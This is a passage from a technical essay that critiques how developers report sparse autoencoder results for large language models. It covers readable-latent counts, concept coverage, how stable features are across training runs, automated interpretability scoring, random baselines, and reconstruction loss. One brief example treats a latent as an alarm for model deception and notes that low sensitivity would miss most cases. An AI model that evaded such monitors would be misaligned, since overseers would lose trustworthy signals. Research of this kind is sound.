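or about a quarter of the headline. With a readable share of 30 percent it would be 3.6 million. Either would still be a remarkable number of nameable units to find inside a model.

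### Estimating the readable share from a sample

No team can read 12 million latents, but it doesn't need to. Suppose judges examine 100 live latents drawn at random and find 70 readable. With $r = 0.70$ for the share in the sample, $n = 100$ for its size and $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, a standard interval (Wilson's) is

$$\frac{r + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

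This interval runs from about 60 to 78 percent, or roughly 7 to 9 million readable latents. A sample of 1,000 with the same share would narrow it to between 67 and 73 percent. The size of the dictionary hardly affects the precision, so a sample of 100 is about as informative for 12 million latents as for 100,000. With an afternoon or two of reading, OpenAI could have reported a number instead of "many".

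The Sonnet paper's comparison of random features with random neurons doesn't give the share of latents that are readable, because it required only a difference in average scores. Calculating that share also requires a minimum score for a latent to count as readable.

The interval is only as reliable as the sample, and the developer has to say which pool of latents the sample came from. In the 70 percent example, a sample from the full list of 34 million, including dead latents, would be expected to contain about 25 readable latents per hundred. The same dictionary could then be correctly described as 25 percent readable, counting all latents, or 70 percent readable, counting only live ones. A reader who took the 25 percent figure and then adjusted it for dead latents would be subtracting them twice.

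The developer also has to say whether every latent had the same chance of selection. Drawing random activations and looking up the latent behind each one favours latents that activate often. In an invented dictionary of 1,000 live latents, 100 activate once per 1,000 tokens, and 90 of those are readable. The other 900 activate once per 100,000 tokens, and 450 of those are readable. In a uniform sample of latents, about 54 percent would be readable. In a sample weighted by activity, the 100 more active latents would make up 92 percent of the draws, and about 87 percent of the draws would be readable. The weighted figure is useful for estimating how often a person could read whatever is active at a given moment, but it is the wrong figure to multiply by a count of latents.

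Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate how well a description matched each activating text, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Even if a developer trusts automated ratings, it needs a rule fixed in advance to turn them into a share of latents that count as readable, such as requiring 80 of 100 randomly chosen activations to score 3. More latents would pass under a looser rule, or under one applied only to the strongest activations. Human judges need the option of answering "no pattern", and more than one of them should read each latent. If one judge passes 70 latents and another passes 50, their disagreement is larger than the sampling error, and the interval of 60 to 78 percent does not account for it.

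### Coverage: starting from the concepts

A dictionary could have only readable latents and still lack features for most of the model's concepts. Coverage is the share of the model's concepts that have a feature in the dictionary, and the London boroughs test is one way to measure it.

For each borough, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short prompt about it and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each latent, and a human rater decided whether any description singled out the concept. The test was fairly strict. For the physicist Richard Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, while "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass. About 60 percent of the boroughs passed this test in the largest dictionary.

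The SAE may still retain some information about the missing 40 percent of boroughs. Several broader features can identify a concept together, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would for New York City. The test can also miss a feature that ranks sixth on the one prompt used. But the lack of a dedicated feature is a practical problem for someone who wants to monitor a particular concept, because there is no single latent to watch.

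Whether a concept gets a feature depends heavily on how common its name is. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 one-word names in each category, and counted each name in text similar to the SAE's training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of *live* latents. For the largest dictionary, that is slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. Rescaling frequency by the live count made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide, which is good evidence that the live count determines coverage. Using the nominal 34 million instead would lead readers to expect the dictionary to reach concepts almost three times rarer than it does.

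By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents. OpenAI likewise thought that a full map of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency matters in the SAE's training text or in Sonnet's, because the two were very similar. If it matters in the SAE's text, a developer could improve coverage of a rare danger by adding examples of it to that text.

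A coverage figure is hard to interpret without the list of items it was measured on, because the same dictionary would score close to 100 percent on famous cities and close to zero on obscure villages. The developer should publish the list, state how common each item is, and confirm that the model has learned it.

A concept can also pass the test and still have an unreliable feature. *A Is for Absorption* describes latents that seem to stand for one concept but fail to activate in some cases where they apparently should. It reports this fault in a task where the right answer is always known, identifying the first letter of a word. For example, a latent for words starting with L may not activate on "lion" because a separate lion latent activates instead. Measuring a feature's sensitivity therefore takes many prompts, even though one successful prompt shows that the feature exists.

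### The count changes with the dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a larger dictionary is just a more complete list of the same things by moving latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. They worked mainly with eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. For each latent in a larger dictionary, they found the direction in the smaller one with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Latents that scored below 0.7 tended to reduce the smaller SAE's error when added to it, so they carried information it had missed, while those above 0.7 mostly repeated what it already had.

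In Lin and Liu's summary, about a third of the larger dictionary's latents are absent from the smaller one, though the share depends on the pair of dictionaries and the similarity cut-off. For the dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, the share was 43 percent, or 657 latents, and adding these to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10 percent. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest direction in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, the sensible cut-off was 0.4.

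So a small dictionary undercounts, but a large one can overcount because the sparsity penalty rewards latents that combine concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six latents, two of them active at a time. A larger one can use nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, combining them this way would turn 200 latents into 10,000, all readable, without adding any colours or shapes. Something similar happens in real dictionaries. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary, a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people and German.

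If a dictionary of 3 million latents had 1 million that were new compared with a dictionary of 1.5 million, the reported count would double, but the other 2 million latents would cover what the smaller dictionary covered with 1.5 million. The Sonnet dictionaries show both splitting and apparent novelty. The San Francisco feature splits as the dictionary grows, while a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries has no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Leask and colleagues did not test dictionaries of that size, so their percentages shouldn't be applied directly to Sonnet.

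Retraining the same SAE from a different random start also changes its latents, though estimates of how much vary widely. Leask and colleagues found that 94 percent of latents had a close match in another GPT-2 dictionary of the same size. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. Their rule was stricter, requiring both the encoder and the decoder to match, but this does not explain most of the gap. They also found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, and is higher for SAEs with the older kind of sparsity penalty than for those that keep a fixed number of latents active.

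Many of the latents without a match were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The share of readable latents can therefore be high in both runs even though the runs have a much smaller share of latents in common.

How much this matters depends on what the unstable latents do. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs on average. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never did. These unstable latents activated less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing them also did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing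 stable latents, even when four times as many were removed. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents together occupy much the same region of the activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to cover the same region but divide it up differently.

That is reassuring about what a dictionary captures but not about counts, because each way of dividing the region produces a different list of latents. "About 8 million readable latents" would describe one training run at one dictionary size on one layer of Sonnet, and could not be used to estimate how many concepts the model has. Sonnet's dictionaries used the older, more stable kind of penalty, but the largest has over 250 times as many latents as the Llama dictionaries, and size reduces stability. A second run from a new random start would show how many of the same latents appear again.

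## What automated interpretability scores show and what they miss

Developers use language models to interpret most latents because there are millions of them, too many for people to read. This produces an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a written description matches a latent's activity. Published scores are often high, but what a high score means depends on which texts the grader was given and what a meaningless latent would have scored on the same test.

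### How a score is made

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduces an open-source, four-step scoring pipeline.

1. Run a large body of text through the model and its SAE, and record where each latent activates. They used 10 million tokens.
2. Show a language model some passages that activate the latent, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a short description. They showed 40 passages of 32 tokens each.
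3. Give the description to a grader, usually another language model, along with fresh passages, and ask it to predict how the latent behaves on them.
4. Compare the grader's answers with the recorded activity.

The methods differ mainly in the third step. In simulation, the grader predicts how strongly the latent activates at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In detection, the grader only sorts whole passages into activating and non-activating ones. In fuzzing, the pipeline marks certain tokens in each passage, and the grader decides whether the marks fit the description. In rubric scoring, the grader sees only passages that activate the latent and rates how well the description fits each one.

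This invented example uses a latent described as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" and six fresh passages, each counted as one token to keep the arithmetic short.

| Passage | Real activity | Simulation predicts | Detection answers | Rubric grade (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A walk across the Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | 10 | active | 3 |
| The Golden Gate Bridge in fog | 8 | 10 | active | 3 |
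| The ferry to Alcatraz | 2 | 0 | inactive | 1 |
| The Brooklyn Bridge | 1 | 0 | inactive | 2 |
| Tolls on the Golden Gate Bridge | 0 | 10 | active | not graded |
| A recipe for lentil soup | 0 | 0 | inactive | not graded |

The simulation score is 0.63, and detection gets three of six passages right, no better than chance. The rubric grades average 2.25, but they can't reflect that the latent is inactive on the toll passage, because the grader never sees that passage. If the Alcatraz, Brooklyn Bridge and toll passages are removed, leaving the two with the strongest activations and the soup passage, the scores for the same latent and description rise to 0.98, 100 percent and the maximum grade of 3.

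The easier sample resembles common practice. According to Paulo and colleagues, the standard sample for simulation mixes a latent's strongest passages with random text, because scoring hundreds of passages per latent is expensive. Descriptions that are too broad can score too well on this mix. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description covering every use of "stop" still earned a high score. Random text seldom contains the word, so the test seldom exposes the mistake. They expect this kind of failure to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

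Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation, so they can cover more passages. With an open Llama model as grader and 100 passages per latent, Paulo and colleagues put the cost of detection at $588 per 100,000 latents. At that price, scoring all 11.7 million live latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary would cost about $69,000, compared with about $26 million for the most expensive form of simulation, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as grader. On 81 descriptions, detection and fuzzing also agreed with human ratings about as well as simulation did, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

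### The tests on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues used two of these methods, with Claude 3 Opus as grader. For the four features they had picked for their plain meanings, Opus rated roughly 1,000 activations each on a rubric:

- 0 if the feature was irrelevant to the text
- 1 if it was only vaguely related, or related to something far from the highlighted words
- 2 if it was loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the text near them
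- 3 if it cleanly identified the highlighted text

The researchers also checked some of the ratings by hand. They plot how often each grade occurred at each activation level and report that strong activations were all highly consistent with the descriptions. They don't state what percentage of activations earned a 3.

The researchers used simulation to compare 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Opus wrote a description of each and then predicted its activity on held-out text. Features scored higher than neurons, both in simulation and when the researchers applied the rubric to random samples. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that SAE latents scored higher than neurons in open models. But the Sonnet results are again shown only in plots. The text gives no averages, intervals or scores for individual features, although the 200 simulation scores would fit on half a page.

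### When the name fits only the strongest activations

In the rubric plots, specificity falls as activations get weaker. Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. The feature may respond weakly to related ideas, as the bridge feature does to other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE may have separated the concepts badly, or overlapping directions may be interfering with one another. The description may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only when activations are weak.

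Paulo and colleagues found direct evidence for the last reason when they split each latent's activations into ten bands by strength and tested descriptions on every band. Descriptions written from the strongest passages were good at ruling out inactive text but missed many of the weaker activations. Descriptions written from the full range lost less accuracy in the weak bands, though some were too vague to be useful. So part of the fall comes from which passages people use to write the descriptions, and a developer could reduce it by choosing different ones.

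Most of a latent's activations are weak, and the plot for the bridge feature suggests that Opus graded a typical activation as irrelevant to the bridge. If so, the name fits the latent's strongest activations but not most of them. If later layers use the weak activations for something else, someone who trusts the name will misread that part of the computation.

The usual reply is that weak activations matter less. Suppose a latent named for the bridge activates 1,000 times. On 100 occasions its activation averages 5, and the text is always about the bridge. On the other 900 it averages 0.2, and only 180 of the texts are about the bridge. The name is right 28 percent of the time by count, but 79 percent when each occasion is weighted by activation strength. Templeton and colleagues argue that the largest activations affect behaviour most, and they have seen specificity improve when small activations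 are rounded down to zero, with little extra reconstruction error. Similarly, the SAE built by Gao and colleagues keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents per token, and they found that this reduced spurious activations.

This reply is good enough for most uses, but it means the latent's name is accurate only above some level of activity. A developer who relies on the name should state that level and how often the latent exceeds it.

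### Why sensitivity is harder to measure

A test of specificity starts from activations the developer has already recorded. A test of sensitivity needs texts about the concept, including those on which the latent did not activate, and somebody has to find or write them without favouring the obvious cases. Templeton and colleagues say they found sensitivity harder to test. They add that many features may represent something narrower than their names suggest, in which case a failure to activate would reflect an inaccurate name rather than a flaw in the feature. Their basic check used the bridge's Wikipedia article, which mentions the bridge very explicitly in its opening sentence.

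Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided the naming problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by leaving out the description. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, asked it for ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of these activated the latent. Their main test used a dictionary of about a million latents for Google's open Gemma 2 2B.

Most latents had high sensitivity, but the automated interpretability score was a poor guide to which ones did, with a correlation of only 0.24. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the language model had written bad passages, human judges compared 62 of the failed passages with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79 percent of the failed passages indistinguishable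 from the originals, compared with 83 percent of real activating passages.

Sensitivity also fell with size, from an average of 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Sonnet's largest dictionary is over thirty times bigger than that, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the trend continues there. These averages may overstate sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues could only test latents that activated at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still activated on shortened passages. This excluded 79 percent of latents at the largest size they tested. A latent for a rare danger would probably be excluded.

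Sensitivity matters more than specificity for anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm. A deception feature with perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 0.2 would never raise a false alarm, but it would miss four in five cases of deception.

### What random baselines score

A score that shows whether an SAE has found something the model learned should fall sharply when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the open Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, trained SAEs on the activations, and scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random numbers each time a word appeared, so that no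 latent could track a word. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and randomised versions differed more in the smaller models, and an earlier Anthropic study of one-layer models had found that scores did separate trained from random.

An SAE trained on a random network can score well because the network still handles a given word consistently. The SAE can therefore learn a latent for that word, and the description "the word *bridge*" is accurate. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the randomised models, latents mostly responded to one token or a few, at every depth. In the trained model, the spread grew in later layers. The score doesn't measure this difference. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the spread is only an indirect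 sign of abstractness, but a developer who describes its features as "highly abstract" still needs evidence of that sort, because latents that each respond to a single word can score just as highly.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE and left the model unchanged. They worked mostly with Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. GPT-4o-mini graded 200 latents from each dictionary by detection, using equal numbers of active and inactive passages. In their best-known result, a partly random SAE scored 0.88 and a normal one scored 0.90.

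In the "partly random" version, each latent's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Training could still supply up to 36 percent of the direction's squared length, and the encoder, which decides when a latent activates, was free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. Scores therefore fall when the pattern of activity is random, but they hardly depend on whether the model uses the latent's direction. The interpretability scores come from a single run. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the metrics, not as a verdict against SAEs.

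The way a test is built can also reveal the correct answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. The site had cut most activating passages so that the strongest token was exactly in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the description, reached an accuracy of 0.979. The language models that used the descriptions averaged 0.838.

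Chen had to reconstruct which tokens the site had marked, and with a more cautious reconstruction the rule's score falls to 0.880. A second rule, which uses only the number of marked tokens, scored 0.969 and does not depend on that reconstruction. Chen found no clear sign that the graders had exploited the position of the marks, and could not show that removing the cue would change which latents rank highest. Still, a score of 0.838 is weaker evidence for a description than it appears, because a rule that uses no description can score higher.

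### Do readable latents steer better?

Developers often present a readable latent and a successful steering experiment together, as if each supported the other. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested the connection on 90 SAEs for three open models, covering five designs and six sparsity levels. Each SAE got a steering score and an interpretability score based on detection. For the steering score, a language model rated whether the output contained the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and remained fluent. The three ratings were then combined into an average that is zero if any of them is zero.

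The interpretability and steering scores were only weakly related. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.298. This means that the SAE with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. This more than doubled the average steering score in all three models, but tau fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

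This design compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether the more readable of two latents in the same dictionary steers better. Paulo and colleagues have some evidence. They amplified single latents in Gemma 2 9B and measured how much the resulting text helped a grader recognise a description of the effect. Latents with lower fuzzing scores did slightly better on average. One of them made the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fitted the texts that activated it. An ordinary score would rate such a latent as unreadable despite its obvious effect on the output.

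The bridge feature passed both kinds of test, and a developer has to run both for every feature it makes claims about. A readability score can't replace a missing steering result, and a low score doesn't show that a latent does nothing.

### What has to accompany a score

The developer should first name the grader and its version, because scores vary by grader. Smaller graders gave lower scores in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama did for the same descriptions. The developer should also name the model that wrote the descriptions and publish the prompts for both models. On the Sonnet rubric, for example, a description can earn a 2 for matching text that is only near the highlighted words, so readers need the rubric's wording to interpret an average of 2.

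Disclosures need to describe the sample in the most detail. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents in each of two open models while varying the source of the text, the random draw of passages, the model that wrote the descriptions and the phrasing. Together these factors accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE. Average scores stayed fairly steady, but the scores of individual latents did not. With simulation, the ten best latents on one draw of passages overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random lists would. A developer that presents its highest-scoring latents from a single draw may therefore be presenting ones that scored well by chance. Detection was the steadiest method overall. Fuzzing, the method that agreed best with human judges, was unreliable under every kind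 of variation, even when only the phrasing of the description changed.

van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist: the text used, how the passages were chosen, the number of draws, the model that wrote the descriptions, and a measure of stability. It is a good start, but it leaves out the grader, the prompts and any random baseline.

The full distribution of scores matters because very different dictionaries can have the same average. A mean detection accuracy of 0.85 could mean that every latent scores 0.85, or that 70 percent score 1 and the other 30 percent score 0.5, which is chance. Anyone planning to rely on a particular latent needs that latent's score, ideally from several draws.

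Training a second SAE on a randomised copy of a large model as a baseline would take a lot of compute. A baseline that takes less is to shuffle the descriptions, so that the grader judges each latent by another latent's description. Chen did this on 49 latents with passages cut from ordinary text at random points, and the simulation score fell from 0.331 to 0.013. That drop is good evidence that the grader was using the descriptions, even though 0.331 looks much less impressive than the scores developers usually publish. Shuffling requires one more grading run and reveals nothing about the model's weights.

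## How much of the model's activity the dictionary rebuilds

Even a high-scoring description of a latent applies only to the part of the activation that the dictionary captures. To measure how much it captures, developers compare the rebuilt activations with the real ones, and they run the model on the rebuilt activations to see how much worse it gets at predicting text.

### Comparing the activations

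The basic measure is the normalised error, also called the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$E = \frac{\mathrm{mean}\,|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}|^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}|^2}$$

As before, $\mathbf{x}$ is the real activation and $\mathbf{r}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation over the test text, so the denominator is the error of a dictionary that outputs this average for every token. Variance explained is $1 - E$.

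Suppose a layer's activations lie at a mean squared distance of 100 from their average, and the copy has a mean squared error of 35. Then $E$ is 0.35, and the dictionary explains 65 percent of the variance. $E$ compares squared lengths, so the errors are longer than 35 percent suggests. The square roots of 100 and 35 are 10 and about 5.9, so a typical activation is 10 units from the average and the copy typically misses it by about 5.9 units, or 59 percent of that distance.

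Papers don't all use the same formula. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides the error variance, summed over dimensions, by the summed variance of the activations. This ignores constant error, so a reconstruction that shifted every activation by the same amount would still score 100 percent. An SAE's learned offsets should remove most such shifts, but readers still need the formula to compare papers closely.

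"Explained" is also purely statistical here, since unreadable latents count as much as readable ones. Gao and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model they could reproduce from explanations alone. They replaced each latent's real activity with the activity that a simple word pattern predicted, rebuilt the activations from those predictions and measured how well GPT-2 small then predicted text. It did better than a baseline that used only pairs of adjacent tokens. That baseline is weak, but the test measures readability and reconstruction together rather than as separate scores.

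Variance explained means little without the average number of active latents per token, usually written $L_0$:

$$L_0 = \mathrm{mean}\left(\text{number of latents with } a_i > 0\right)$$

Say the invented dictionary uses an average of 200 latents per token. Using more would improve the copy but leave more descriptions to read, and Gao and colleagues point out that rebuilding becomes trivial as the count approaches the number of values in the activation. A very low count can also mislead, because, as they note, an infinitely large dictionary could copy every activation perfectly with one latent each and reveal no structure. The average also doesn't show how much the count varies between tokens. The dictionary could use 200 latents on every token, or 20 on most and 2,000 on a few.

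### Running the model on the copy

Rebuilt activations can be close to the originals and still lack information the model uses. To check, researchers replace a layer's activations with the rebuilt ones, run the remaining layers and measure the next-token loss. This loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the invented case, the loss is 2.0 with the original activations and 2.2 with the rebuilt ones, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 14 and 11 percent.

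An increase of 0.2 is hard to judge by itself, so developers often convert it to loss recovered:

$$R = \frac{\ell_{\text{base}} - \ell_{\text{rebuilt}}}{\ell_{\text{base}} - \ell_{\text{true}}}$$

The baseline, $\ell_{\text{base}}$, is the loss after the researchers destroy the layer's information. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this by setting the whole activation to zero, a common choice. A score of 1 then means the copy works as well as the original, 0 means it works no better than zeros, and a negative score means it works worse than zeros. If zeroing the invented layer raises the loss to 10, the dictionary recovers (10 − 2.2) / (10 − 2.0), or 97.5 percent.

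That baseline is very easy to beat, because a loss of 10 is close to the roughly 10.8 that random guessing among 50,000 tokens would give. Replacing the real activation with the average one also removes the information about the current token, but usually does less damage to the layers that follow. If the loss with the average activation is 4.0, the same dictionary recovers (4.0 − 2.2) / (4.0 − 2.0), or 90 percent, so the apparent shortfall rises from 2.5 to 10 percent.

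Gao and colleagues reject the zero baseline for this reason and propose a compute-equivalent loss. It answers the question of how much compute somebody would need to train an ordinary model with a loss of 2.2. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.05, the ratio is

$$\frac{C_{\text{true}}}{C_{\text{equivalent}}} = \left(\frac{\ell_{\text{rebuilt}}}{\ell_{\text{true}}}\right)^{1/0.05} = 1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$$

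A developer could therefore describe the invented dictionary in any of these ways:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Variance explained | 65% |
| Active latents per token | 200 |
| Increase in loss | 0.2 |
| Loss recovered, zero baseline | 97.5% |
| Loss recovered, average-activation baseline | 90% |
| Compute-equivalent loss | A model trained with almost seven times less compute |

The last line rests on two simplifications. The exponent is invented, and an exponent of 0.1 would give a ratio of only 2.6. The formula also assumes that loss can fall to zero, but some text is unpredictable for any model. If 1.0 of the loss were unavoidable and the exponent of 0.05 applied to the rest, the ratio would be $1.2^{20}$, or about 38. Readers can't check a compute-equivalent figure without the curve used to calculate it. The figure also doesn't mean that a model running on the copy behaves like a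 smaller model. A smaller model tends to be somewhat worse at most things, while a model running on the copy could do well on common text and fail completely on one rare topic.

Every measure based on average loss can hide that kind of failure. If the copy raised the loss from 2 to 10 on one token in 10,000, the average would rise by only 0.0008. Lower loss on some tokens can also offset higher loss on others. Gao and colleagues therefore also measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's predicted probabilities before and after the replacement, so changes in either direction increase it.

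Loss recovered also differs little between dictionaries when many latents are active. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries whose training budgets differed by up to a hundredfold. In one group, loss recovered stayed between 0.988 and 0.997, while a score for avoiding absorption (latents failing to activate where they should) ranged from 0.73 to 0.90. These dictionaries had about 1,400 to 2,000 active latents per token, so even the worst could rebuild the activations well enough to keep the loss low.

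### The 2024 figures for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton and colleagues report that all three Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token. The 65 percent in the invented case comes from this figure, so the calculated 59 percent is an upper limit for Sonnet. They give only one lower bound for all three dictionaries, which doesn't show how much the largest improved on the smallest, and they don't state what text they measured it on. They trained the dictionaries on text without chat transcripts, so the explained variance could be lower in Sonnet's normal conversations.

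The text of the paper doesn't report downstream loss. The "loss" it discusses at length in connection with scaling is the SAE's own training loss. The steering experiments don't measure downstream loss from the dictionary's reconstruction either, because before running the later layers, the researchers added back the activity the dictionary had missed. Sonnet could therefore talk about being a bridge in fluent English even if the dictionary had missed much of the activity Sonnet needed to do so.

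For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues studied a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, using passages of 64 tokens. With their 16-million-latent dictionary in place, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's public announcement gave the same result, comparing performance to that of a model trained with "roughly 10x less compute". Gao and colleagues also reported the dictionary's zero-baseline score, 98.2 percent, in a footnote "for completeness". A reader who saw only that score would think the dictionary had captured nearly everything, so OpenAI deserves credit for leading with the less flattering figure.

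Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for the normalised error of their dictionaries in the GPT-4 family. One part of it shrinks as the dictionary grows. The other depends only on $k$, the number of active latents, and with their fitted constants it comes to

$$E_{\text{floor}} \approx 0.267 \times k^{-0.085}$$

With 128 active latents, the error floor is about 0.18, so by this formula no dictionary with that many active latents, however large, would explain more than about 82 percent of the variance. At 16 million latents, the formula gives a total error of about 0.23. These are extrapolations from a fitted curve, and the floor can't be literally true for an infinite dictionary because, as the researchers point out, such a dictionary could copy every activation perfectly. But the fit suggests that at realistic sizes, adding latents won't remove most of the remaining error. The researchers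 also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so we can't assume the 2024 figures hold for today's models.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

Some newer figures for open models are far higher than Sonnet's 65 percent, but a single direction can account for nearly all of the variance explained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with 64 active latents per token on ten open models. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance. About 99.9 percent of the variance in that model lies along one direction, which comes from massive activations. These are huge values that appear in a few dimensions at certain tokens, often the first one, largely regardless of the text. The dictionaries rebuilt this direction almost perfectly but missed 33 percent of the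 variance in all other directions.

The total error is a weighted average. If the main direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

$$E = w\,E_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,E_{\text{rest}}$$

When $E_{\text{main}}$ is close to zero, the error outside the main direction is about $E/(1-w)$. For Qwen, this was about 890 times the reported error. Across the models tested, the standard dictionaries missed between 12 and 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction.

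Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the main direction before training and add it back afterwards. This cut the error outside that direction by 33.9 percent for Qwen and by 0.8 to 4.9 percent for the other models. More than a fifth of Qwen's activity outside the main direction was still unexplained. Another method, which evens out the size of all directions before training, cut the Qwen error outside the main direction by 39.4 percent but made the total error 2.4 times as large. A developer who judged that dictionary only by its total error would reject it despite the improvement outside the main direction.

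The main direction also distorts rankings of which latents matter most. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan removed one latent at a time and ranked the latents by how much the loss rose. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second training run. Many of these latents just divided up the main direction in different ways. When Delisle and Tan excluded latents aligned with that direction, between 77.5 and 96 percent of the new top 50 had a match, depending on the model.

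Whether a published score has this problem depends on choices that papers often don't mention. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the main direction's share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen the share was still 99.7 percent. On raw activations, the error outside the main direction was 10.9 times the total error for one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, but only 1.03 times after OpenAI's usual step of rescaling every activation to the same length. Gao and colleagues rescaled GPT-4's activations in the same way, so their error figures are probably much less affected.

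Templeton and colleagues multiplied all of Sonnet's activations by a single constant, which doesn't shrink a dominant direction relative to the others. If half of Sonnet's variance lay along one direction and the dictionary rebuilt it perfectly, up to 70 percent of the remaining variance would be unexplained. The paper doesn't show whether Sonnet has such a direction, although the researchers mention several features that activate strongly on the token that marks the start of a text.

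Google's release of dictionaries for its open Gemma 3 models is a better example of disclosure. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) define their measures in *Gemma Scope 2* and say they ran them on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, drawn from the same kind of text as the training data, with special tokens excluded. They give the results mostly as plots. Unexplained variance was roughly the same at the three places they compared in each layer, but the increase in loss was consistently higher in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. Variance explained is therefore not a reliable substitute for downstream loss. Because Google released the weights, Delisle and Tan could test these dictionaries themselves, and they found that the error outside the main direction was typically about twice the total error.

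The errors of Anthropic's later cross-layer dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku affect attribution graphs and can't be compared directly with these percentages.

### What the missing part could contain

Researchers often call the unexplained part of a model's activity "dark matter". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that authors use the term for several different quantities, so their percentages aren't interchangeable.

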